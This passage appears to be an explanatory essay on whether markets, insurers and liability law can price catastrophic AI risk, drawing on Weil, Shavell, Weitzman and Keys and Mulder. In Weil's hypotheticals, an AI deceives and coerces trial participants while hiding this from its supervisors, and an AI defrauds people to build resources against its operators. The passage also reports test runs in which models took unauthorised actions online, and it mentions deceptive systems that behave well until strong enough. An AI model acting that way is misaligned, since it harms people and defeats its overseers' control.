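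Shen points out that investors can protect themselves against one company's misfortunes by holding shares in many companies, so they do not demand a higher return for that risk. The risk still lowers the share price, because it reduces expected profits. Investors demand a higher return only when a danger affects many companies at once or when some investors refuse to own the shares. Shen cites research finding that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies earn higher returns, partly because many institutions avoid them and partly because the companies face a greater risk of lawsuits. Such companies pay more for capital, so investors can penalise a harmful business even when the harm falls on other people.

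The best argument for expecting investors to discipline AI developers is that a company can lose its licence or its customers without causing a catastrophe. If a minor accident could trigger a shutdown, investors have a reason to worry about carelessness long before it kills anyone. The precautions that prevent the minor accident may also prevent a larger one.

Investors price what a company will lose, which can be very different from the harm it causes. Limited liability caps their loss at what they invested, and they lose much less if no one can prove in court who was responsible or if the government protects the company because it is important to national security. Investors might also mark a share down over copyright claims or unpopular policies unrelated to catastrophe, which would make a low share price a poor guide to how dangerous the developer is.

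### Why AI shares can rise as the danger grows

Anyone looking for extinction risk in AI companies' share prices also has to allow for the possibility of enormous profits. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models how the two interact. AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline, and he warns that a later result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated. The share-price results do not depend on it.

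In the model, a singularity is a sudden leap in AI productivity. It raises the economy's total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 per cent less than before. Most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household cannot buy. Publicly traded AI companies also gain, and their part of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. The household buys their shares as a partial hedge because they pay off if it loses much of its income to a singularity. This demand raises their price even if nobody expects AI to make ordinary people richer.

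Chen measures the effect with the price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend. In the table, the chance of extinction is the chance that a singularity, if it happens, kills everyone.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

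If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, adding a 20 per cent chance that it brings extinction cuts the value of AI shares by about 23 per cent and that of other shares by about 10 per cent. AI shares lose more here because extinction comes only with a singularity, and so removes some of the futures in which they would have done best.

The offset is only partial. If investors moved from the beliefs in the first row to those in the last, they would go from seeing no extinction risk to seeing a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, yet the price of AI shares would nearly double. The exact figures depend on Chen's assumptions, including a household that is strongly averse to risk, and he matches them only loosely to real share prices. Still, the model shows that a boom in AI shares is not evidence that investors consider AI safe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also reject share prices as a gauge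 in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, adding that faster growth could lower share prices by raising the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

### What a trader can gain by being right

The profit motive gives investors good reason to price disasters that leave markets open. A trader who realised that one developer's coding agents were likely to shut down thousands of businesses could sell its shares short and profit when the accident happened. After placing the bet, the trader would also have a reason to publish the evidence, because that would make the price fall sooner. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to research that Chow and colleagues review, shares in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles fell further than others. Investors could profit from distinguishing between those companies as long as war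 was avoided or a stock exchange survived it.

A trader who bets on extinction has to be paid before it happens. Chow and colleagues suggest betting that interest rates will rise, for example by shorting long-term government bonds. They estimate the possible gain from the $17 trillion of US government bonds in private hands, whose value falls by about 4 per cent for each percentage point that rates rise. A rise of three points would cut their value by about $2 trillion, or by about $1 trillion if rates rose only on bonds of more than ten years. Chow and colleagues consider it unlikely that sophisticated investors would ignore so much money. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about making this kind of bet.

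The bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. A trader who is right about extinction but cannot persuade anyone else will lose, and may have to close the position years before the catastrophe if rates fall. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that killed everyone overnight would leave the market no chance to correct itself, but they reply that this objection requires both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who fail to see it coming. Their reply is fair if the danger builds up in public over several years, but weaker if the decisive evidence appears inside a developer shortly before the disaster, or if investors see the warnings and disagree about what they mean.

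Someone who expects extinction can also borrow and spend now, without waiting for other investors to agree. In the essay's example, a person who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction within a year borrows $10 at zero interest and expects, on average, to repay only $5. The loan is attractive at any interest rate below 100 per cent. But one person can borrow only a limited amount, and even a billionaire's extra spending would barely affect interest rates in a world bond market. Rates would move noticeably only if a great many people shared the fear and saved less, or if large investors expected many people to do so soon.

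## The case that the largest losses stay out of every price

Insurers and investors study a danger because it could cost them money. Their losses from an AI catastrophe could be only a small fraction of everyone else's, so even a well-informed market might leave most of the loss out of its prices. Sceptics expect this for several reasons. A few apply to any accident that hurts bystanders, and the rest matter only when the loss is enormous or leaves no survivors.

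### Companies that can lose only what they have

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how people and companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders him to pay $30,000 or $100,000 for an accident, so he treats the two accidents as equally bad.

In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident costing L. The best choice for society makes the total of care and expected harm as small as possible:

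x + p(x)L

Suppose the company is liable for any accident it causes, but its assets, y, are worth less than L. If it wants the highest average profit, it will minimise a different sum:

x + p(x)y

Each dollar spent on care now seems to save less than it really does, so the company spends too little on it. If it has few enough assets, it spends nothing. It may also enter a business it ought to avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

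A frontier developer may have far more to lose than that company, but it could also cause far more harm. Suppose a developer is worth $1.75 trillion, has $300 million of liability cover, and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm.

| Who bears the loss | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Yearly gain from halving the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
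| The developer's owners | At most $1.75 trillion | At most $1.75 billion | At most $875 million |
| The insurer | $300 million | $300,000 | $150,000 |

A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth up to $5 billion a year to society, but the owners would reject it if it cost more than $875 million. The insurer has almost no reason to care whether they adopt it. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, this policy would cost at least $18 million a year, so even removing the risk of catastrophe would justify a discount of less than 2 per cent.

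The choice of liability rule can narrow the gap. Suppose the safeguard costs $1.2 billion a year. Under strict liability the owners would refuse it, because it saves them at most $875 million. Under a negligence rule that required the safeguard, installing it would free them from all liability. That could save them $1.75 billion, so they would buy it. Shavell therefore finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence, which counts against Trout's preference for strict liability. But a negligence rule helps only if courts know which precautions to require, and those are much harder to identify for frontier AI than for a factory.

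Shavell also uses numbers to show why these companies are reluctant to buy full insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses his victims would otherwise bear. In the AI example, full cover at a fair price would cost $10 billion a year and save the owners at most $1.75 billion.

A law could make companies buy liability insurance anyway, but this creates a risk of moral hazard. In Shavell's model, a company that must buy full cover takes no care if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. It might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again finds that the benefit of compulsory insurance depends on what insurers can observe.

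Compulsory insurance would have a different weakness for the richest developers. If one company can buy at most $20 billion of cover, insurance would give a start-up worth $5 billion five times as much money to pay claims, but would give a developer worth $1.75 trillion only about 1 per cent more. Insurers could make the richer company safer by inspecting it and setting conditions, but their cover would barely increase the share of a $10 trillion loss that could be paid.

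The judgment-proof problem can arise in all three bands of loss. A start-up could be unable to pay for losses even in the lowest band, while the richest developers might be able to pay for some societal losses. Even then, victims would probably collect much less than the company was worth before the disaster, because a disaster that large would destroy most of its market value.

### No payment after extinction

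An insurer could promise to pay a trillion dollars if humans went extinct and charge nothing for it, because nobody would be alive to make a claim. A policy that covered extinction would cost the same as one that excluded it, so the premium would not reflect the risk of extinction.

Lawsuits have the same limit. Gabriel Weil is a law professor who wants liability to be the main tool for governing AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls extinction "practically non-compensable", along with disasters that stop the courts from working and losses too large for anyone to pay. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost roughly the $10 trillion in the example above.

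Weil also points out that in almost every American state, a family can sue for what it lost when a relative died, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. Under this rule, the damages would logically be zero if everyone died quickly and painlessly. Weil doubts that a court would accept this conclusion, but he wants states to change the rule because it also undervalues deaths in smaller disasters.

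A developer's owners and staff would also die, which gives them some reason for caution, but Weil replies that their own loss is tiny compared with the world's. He imagines a company whose project has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and an even chance of making $100 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would have an expected cost of $80 billion. That exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion, so the project is bad for the world. But owners who counted only the loss of their $1.75 trillion company would put the expected cost at $1.75 million.

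This argument applies only to extinction and to disasters that destroy the legal and financial systems. After a pandemic that killed millions, insurers could still pay up to the limits of their policies. Extinction risk could raise interest rates, but no one could tell from higher rates which developer was responsible.

### Victims who take no part in the sale

A hospital that an AI model disables may never have bought access to the model, and so had no influence on its price. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, contrasts this with the products that Underwriters Laboratories tests. Manufacturers pay for rigorous tests because the people those products might hurt are usually the people who buy them.

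This problem exists in every band of loss, and liability is the standard remedy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability suits AI better than it suits climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. An AI model's danger is hard to measure in advance, but a victim may be able to show which system caused the harm.

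To win a negligence case, a victim must prove who was responsible and also name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts would not count a decision never to build the system as such a precaution, and Weil says nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. He would rather have courts treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. Courts could do this without a new law, but he does not expect them to by default.

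Some harms would escape even strict liability because the chain of causes is too long. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system too early that hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the accident, but no court would make Meta pay.

### When rivals carry on

One developer may also be unable to reduce the total risk by much. Suppose five developers each run a separate 0.1 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to about 0.5 per cent. If one halves its risk, the total falls only to about 0.45 per cent. If that developer slows down and its customers move to rivals that take more risk as they grow, the total may not fall at all.

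Competition discourages restraint most when the danger is extinction, because a developer's owners would lose everything no matter which company was at fault. By holding back, they would lose market share and become only slightly safer. In a smaller catastrophe, the developer at fault would owe damages, so a careful company would save money even if its rivals were careless. A premium based on each developer's own conduct can therefore still encourage care under competition, though it may look small compared with the profits from moving first.

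Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that lawsuits leave parts of this problem unsolved. Even companies that paid for all the harm they caused would do too little safety research, since rivals share the benefit. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws, where foreign victims would struggle to collect damages. If governments took over AI development, officials would respond much more to political pressure than to the threat of damages. Weil suggests research subsidies and treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments, but admits that an agreement with China may not be feasible.

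Weil's 2026 essay also supports making every frontier developer pay a share when any one of them causes a catastrophe. Five developers worth $1.75 trillion each could, on paper, cover $8.75 trillion of a $10 trillion loss, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But the disaster might wipe out much of that value before anyone could collect, and the arrangement would do nothing about extinction.

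### Estimates that depend on the extreme tail

Even someone who wanted to price the whole loss would have trouble estimating it. Larger disasters are usually rarer, so the expected loss depends on whether their probability falls faster than the damage grows. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme events falls at least exponentially with their size, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly.

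Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed probability curve for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 6°C, the fat-tailed curve gives 6 per cent and the thin-tailed one 2 per cent. For at least 10°C, they give 1.4 per cent and 0.00007 per cent, a 20,000-fold difference. Because the curves match at moderate warming, we cannot tell from evidence about moderate warming which curve is right.

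To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI accident costing $1 billion, and larger accidents come in steps, each ten times as costly as the last. Each step could be a hundred times rarer than the one before, or only five times rarer.

| Cost of the accident | Expected yearly loss if each step is 100 times rarer | Expected yearly loss if each step is 5 times rarer |
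|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $100,000 | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $10,000 | $80 million |
| $10 trillion | $1,000 | $160 million |
| Total | About $11 million | $310 million |

In the more dangerous world, more than half of the expected loss comes from the largest accident in the table, and adding a $100 trillion accident would double the total to $630 million. Ten years without a $10 billion accident would be little evidence of which world is real, because such an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years in the safer world and once in 500 years in the more dangerous one.

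An insurer could still sell a policy that paid no more than $1 billion for any accident. Its expected payout would be about $10 million a year in the safer world and $12.5 million in the more dangerous one. The insurer can price its own share of the risk fairly well because the limit caps its losses. But the premiums would be similar in both worlds, although the expected harm is 28 times greater in the more dangerous one, so the public could learn very little about the danger from a correctly priced policy.

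Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave the general argument. People have to estimate the shape of a distribution from limited data, and allowing for their uncertainty about the shape makes the tail fatter. If there is also no known limit to the possible damage, the amount society should pay to avoid a catastrophe can become arbitrarily large. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on people's preferences and the structure of the uncertainty. Weitzman agreed that assuming a limit on the damage would make the amount finite, but said the amount would then depend heavily on a limit that nobody knew how to choose.

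This difficulty is greater for some hazards than for others. Astronomers can estimate fairly well how often large asteroids strike from orbits and past collisions. Weitzman doubted that engineered crops would overrun wild plants, because natural selection had already tested a huge number of genetic combinations. He listed runaway computer systems among a few dangers that might rival catastrophic climate change, though in 2009 his intuition was that climate change was more serious. His argument applies well to frontier AI, which has no long accident record and no obvious natural limit on the harm it could do. The argument matters a great deal for societal losses and extinction, but little for losses that private insurers can pay in full.

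### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for the danger beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which entitles them to $10 million in total compensation. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

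Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the punitive award to one victim. N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure for all compensable injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth.

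Dividing by expected harm matters because a near miss may never happen. If the drug trial had only a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, CT would be $1 million and the formula would award the participants a total of $20 billion. The developer's expected bill would then be $2 billion, as intended. Weil suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, but this would produce an award of only $2 billion and an expected bill of $200 million. If the chance of a near miss were 1 per cent, the right award would be $200 billion. An award that size would bankrupt many companies, so the judgment-proof problem returns when near misses are rare.

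American law would have to change before any court could do this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which is worse than ordinary carelessness and harder to prove. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution limits their size, and many states have added their own caps (Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group, 2023). Judges are wary of punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and Weil's award in the drug case is 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law article, adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened.

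Weil therefore puts more hope in legislation. Legislatures have usually made suing harder, but he thinks they might accept liability rules if the alternative were a ban on advanced AI. A statute would also let developers know the rule before the first accident, which is essential if AI advances faster than the courts can decide cases.

Estimating N would be harder than changing the law. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. The result would be a minimum, because there may be routes that nobody has listed. Experts could also agree about the accident in court and still disagree enormously about the tail, as in the invented example above. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. He adds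 that developers will face roughly the right incentive if juries' errors are not all in the same direction. With so little experience of AI catastrophes, there is no good way to check whether juries consistently estimate too high or too low.

### What a near miss can reveal

People can learn about the risk of catastrophe from a near miss only if a catastrophe could begin the same way. Weil's examples include an AI system that defrauds people online to build resources before its operators shut it down. Such an accident would show that the system was willing to act against its operators, and investigators could study how far it might have gone. But a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed might give no warning.

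Developers could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil's formula discourages this by giving more weight to injuries closely linked to the catastrophic risk, but it has no effect if a developer prevents every failure that could lead to a court case. Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few near misses.

Compulsory insurance was meant to help, because a developer has to pay premiums before anything goes wrong and an insurer may be more cautious than an optimistic founder. But in his 2026 essay Weil largely agrees with the sceptics about the pricing of the largest losses, conceding that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. An insurer could not pay for the worst catastrophes either, so it would have no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. Weil now wants compulsory cover for losses that insurers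 can pay, a duty on insurers to publish honest risk assessments, and public oversight of the remaining danger.

Weil still expects insurance to reduce those losses indirectly, because many precautions work against both small and large accidents. A security breach in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he thinks the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. The breach is good evidence that an accident small enough to pay for can reveal a weakness that matters in a much larger one. It is less reassuring about a system that passes every test while under control, because an insurer would have no claims to learn from and no visible fault to correct.

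## Can insurers price a risk without a loss record?

Insurers cover some disasters for which they have no past claims. No hurricane has destroyed modern Miami, but reinsurers quote a price every year to cover that risk. Whether they could also price an AI catastrophe depends on what they use in place of past claims.

### How reinsurers price a hurricane

Reinsurers rely on catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of disasters and the damage they would do. A hurricane model first generates thousands of simulated years of storms that fit the weather record and the physics of the atmosphere. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every insured building and then the likely damage, which depends on details such as the age of the roof. Finally, it applies the terms of the contract. If the storms in 100 of 10,000 simulated years would trigger the full payout on a $100 million contract,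 and the storms in the other years would trigger no payout, the expected loss is $1 million a year, or 1 per cent of the maximum payout.

These simulations still depend on a record, but it consists of meteorologists' measurements of thousands of storms and engineers' observations of what a given wind does to a given roof. Modellers can check each step separately, even if nobody has seen the steps combine in the worst possible way. They can also account for recent changes in climate and land use. For this reason, Keys and Mulder's study of American home insurance measures hurricane and wildfire risk with models from the First Street Foundation, a private group, rather than with the federal government's risk index, which rests largely on past losses.

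Reinsurers also limit their losses from mispricing a risk. Their contracts usually last a year, so a reinsurer that has underestimated a danger can raise its price at the next renewal. It can spread its capital over disasters on several continents, as in the valley example at the start. Because it loses its own money if it charges too little, it has a reason to pay for good models. Keys and Mulder say that investors in reinsurers and catastrophe bonds (bonds whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens) have the deepest expertise in catastrophe modelling in insurance.

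### What homeowners' premiums show

If reinsurers are responding to climate risk, households in dangerous places should be paying more. Public data on premiums were too coarse and out of date to show this, so Keys and Mulder calculated premiums from mortgage records. Most American borrowers make one monthly payment that covers the loan, property tax and home insurance. Keys and Mulder subtract the principal, interest and tax to get the insurance premium, and adjust for borrowers who also pay for mortgage insurance. The first version of the study, in 2024, had over 47 million premiums, and the November 2025 revision has over 74 million, for the years 2014 to 2024. The estimates contain some errors because a few borrowers pay for flood insurance or homeowners' association fees through the same account. Keys and Mulder follow the premium on the same loan from year to year so that changes in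 the mix of houses don't distort the trend.

The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28 per cent after inflation. Higher building costs explain about 35 per cent of the rise, and a higher charge for disaster risk explains another 20 per cent. Households in a zip code with one standard deviation more disaster risk (a common measure of how widely places differ) paid about $220 a year extra in 2017 and $615 extra in 2024. Keys and Mulder had first estimated that this extra charge rose from $300 to nearly $500, and Keys, in his 2025 summary, reported a rise from $250 in 2018 to $425 in 2023. The size of the increase depends on the data and method, but in every version the charge rose by well over half.

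Reinsurance prices doubled over about the same period. Keys and Mulder tested whether this was driving up premiums by comparing places with similar expected losses but different exposure to catastrophes. They treated a place as more exposed if it faced hurricanes and wildfires and its past losses had tended to occur together, because insurers need more reinsurance for such places. In the most exposed tenth of zip codes, higher reinsurance prices added $425 to the average premium in 2024. Insurers also cancelled policies in the most exposed counties, so some households lost their policies instead of being charged more.

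The results also suggest that reinsurers look beyond past claims. Premiums responded most to reinsurance prices in the places where First Street's models project more dangerous hurricanes and wildfires by 2053. Nobody has a reason to charge for the storms of 2053 in a one-year contract, so Keys and Mulder infer that investors think the danger has already started to grow. But investors had also watched two decades of severe hurricanes and wildfires. They were revising a well-tested model after a run of bad years, which is much easier than pricing a kind of disaster that has never happened.

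### How much of the price is risk

Reinsurance prices can also double when the danger has hardly changed. Suppose investors put up the full $100 million for the hurricane contract in advance, so that it is fully collateralised. Leaving out expenses, the premium is the expected loss plus a risk load, which here is the extra return that investors want:

| Yearly expected loss | Extra return investors want | Premium |
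|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6% | $7 million |
| $1 million | 10% | $11 million |
| $2 million | 6% | $8 million |
| $5 million | 6% | $11 million |

If investors raise the extra return they want from 6 to 10 per cent, the premium goes up by $4 million, even though the hurricane is no more likely. Doubling the expected loss would add only $1 million. An outsider who sees the premium rise from $7 million to $11 million cannot tell whether the expected loss is five times as great or investors want a higher return.

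Catastrophe reinsurance rates fell at the 2025 and 2026 renewals, though hurricanes and wildfires are unlikely to have become less dangerous. A more likely explanation is that high prices attracted new capital, which Keys and Mulder note has often brought prices back down. The cost of capital could also affect premiums in the long run. In the 2024 version of their paper, climate change would add $700 a year by 2053 to the premiums of the 5 per cent of homeowners most exposed to it if reinsurance stayed as expensive as it was in 2023, but only $480 if reinsurance returned to its 2018 price.

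State regulation can move premiums further from the risk. Keys and Mulder cite research by Oh and colleagues, who found that regulators limit how far insurers can adjust their rates, and that insurers recover some climate losses from customers in safer, less regulated states. Premiums may then be too low in dangerous places and too high in safe ones. Another study they cite found that the price of wildfire cover in California depends on how sophisticated the insurer's model is, which lets insurers with better models pick out the safer homes. An AI insurer that could not tell careful developers from careless ones would likewise lose the careful ones to its rivals.

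Reinsurance prices contain information about climate danger, but separating that information from the cost of capital took a very large dataset. Keys and Mulder could compare thousands of places that faced the same reinsurance market in the same year. A similar comparison would be hard for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the terms of their insurance are mostly private.

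### How insurers have responded to AI

Until recently most insurers covered AI losses without charging for them. Their general liability, professional liability and cyber policies covered these losses because the wording did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated in July 2026 that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers similarly covered terrorism without charging for it before September 2001.

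In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and other content). Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each form removes:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
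- CG 40 48 removes cover for personal and advertising injury only.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on a company's products and completed work.

Some insurers wrote broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's version applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's mention of AI might be enough for the insurer to refuse to pay. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, the news site The Information reported that state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

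The filings show that many insurers want the option to exclude AI, but not yet that they are using it, since an approved exclusion is optional. AIG won approval for its exclusion but said it had no plans to apply it. In Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026), several people in the industry said they rarely saw the new exclusions in American policies. Liability insurers were competing hard for customers in the first half of 2026, and few wanted to offer less cover than their rivals. London insurers had not followed the Americans at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July, thought insurers would probably start using the exclusions soon but said nobody would know how widely until customers renewed their policies.

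Specialist insurers are moving the other way. Armilla, which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's of London market, covers losses from AI errors up to $25 million per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Frontier developers can buy more, but very little compared with what they might owe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that supply frontier models. Anthropic's copyright settlement, which was for financial harm, cost $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

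*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes the market in May 2026 in more detail, comparing 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently read insurers' public materials and judged the position on each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
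| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

Insurers claimed to cover the threat in slightly more than half of the cases where they had taken any position. That is an upper limit, because the study counts advertised coverage, and the contracts may cover less. The count also gives every threat the same weight, regardless of its potential cost. Only one of the 55 threats is a failure that strikes many insured companies at once, and none of the products covers an insurer or reinsurer against the resulting claims.

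A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Public reports probably miss most cases of drift, because a company has no reason to announce that its software has become slightly worse. Even so, the mismatch suggests that insurers first cover the failures they can define and measure, which may not be the most harmful.

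### Which insurability tests AI fails

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's international think tank, the Geneva Association, applies Berliner's nine insurability criteria to generative AI.

| What an insurer wants | Assessment for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Hard to judge unless someone has systematically validated the system |
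| The largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| The average loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation could make it high |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Little data so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
| The client knows little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
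| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Customers accept the limits on cover | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
| The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues identify the largest possible loss, the average loss and the client's knowledge as the worst problems. CSIS's summary of their report lists the same three in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another, and it gives the number of other criteria under strain as both five and six. The exact count matters little because the Geneva Association calls the ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. More importantly, the report covers only the risks to businesses that use generative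 AI and leaves harms to society for separate study. Frontier developers' catastrophic risks would presumably rate worse on most of the criteria.

The average loss is hard to estimate because similar failures can have very different costs. CSIS's examples range from the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. They also include the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used a deepfake of its executives. A few large claims can therefore change the average dramatically.

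Hurricanes also do badly on some of these criteria, because they cause enormous losses and hit thousands of policyholders at once. Reinsurers cover them anyway, by setting limits and charging for capital. They can do this partly because a homeowner in Florida knows no more about next year's hurricanes than reinsurers do. But an AI developer knows far more about its systems than any insurer does, and the businesses that use those systems know more than insurers about how they are used. CSIS considers this gap in knowledge AI's most fundamental failure on the criteria, and the comparison with hurricanes supports that view.

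Insurers have only begun to fill the gap in their data. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025, most answers were based on "views and opinions rather than data", because insurers collected little information about how clients used AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, companies that had already suffered severe AI failures had more demand for cover than others. An insurer that charged everyone the same would therefore tend to attract the riskiest customers.

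The most capable systems can be the hardest to assess. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The restriction may have made the public safer, but it also kept underwriters (the people who decide what to insure and at what price) from examining the model. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The critics Schwarcz and Wolff predicted this problem, in which safer developers pay about as much for insurance as careless ones.

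### Using tests in place of claims

Insurers do not always need a long claims record to price a risk. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Under its aiSure policy, the insurer and the client agree on an error rate for a particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re's experts examine the system beforehand and use its measured error rate to set the price.

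Testing works well for common errors. If a system makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 representative tests, its error rate is about 2 per cent, with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so an insurer could sensibly guarantee a rate below 3 per cent. Rare errors are much harder to measure. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that handled a million such tasks a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Nobody could run enough tests to measure a one-in-a-billion failure directly, and the failure might depend on circumstances that the tests never reproduced.

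Insurers would therefore need something like a catastrophe model, which estimates the risk of a rare disaster from several better-understood steps that lead to it. There is some evidence about the first step, which is how often a system behaves dangerously. In August 2026, according to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. That rate, about 8 per cent, is high enough to measure. But to calculate a premium, an insurer would also need to know how closely the tests resemble ordinary use, how often an unauthorised action does damage, and how much damage it does. None of the summer's incidents caused substantial harm, so they provide very little evidence about the size of the losses.

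Hurricanes are also easier to model because the physics of wind stays the same. An AI system's behaviour can change with an update, and the world around it can change too. Gallagher Re estimates that the time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent carried out the rest of the operation. Cyber insurers had assumed that a sophisticated attack needs a team of skilled and expensive criminals.

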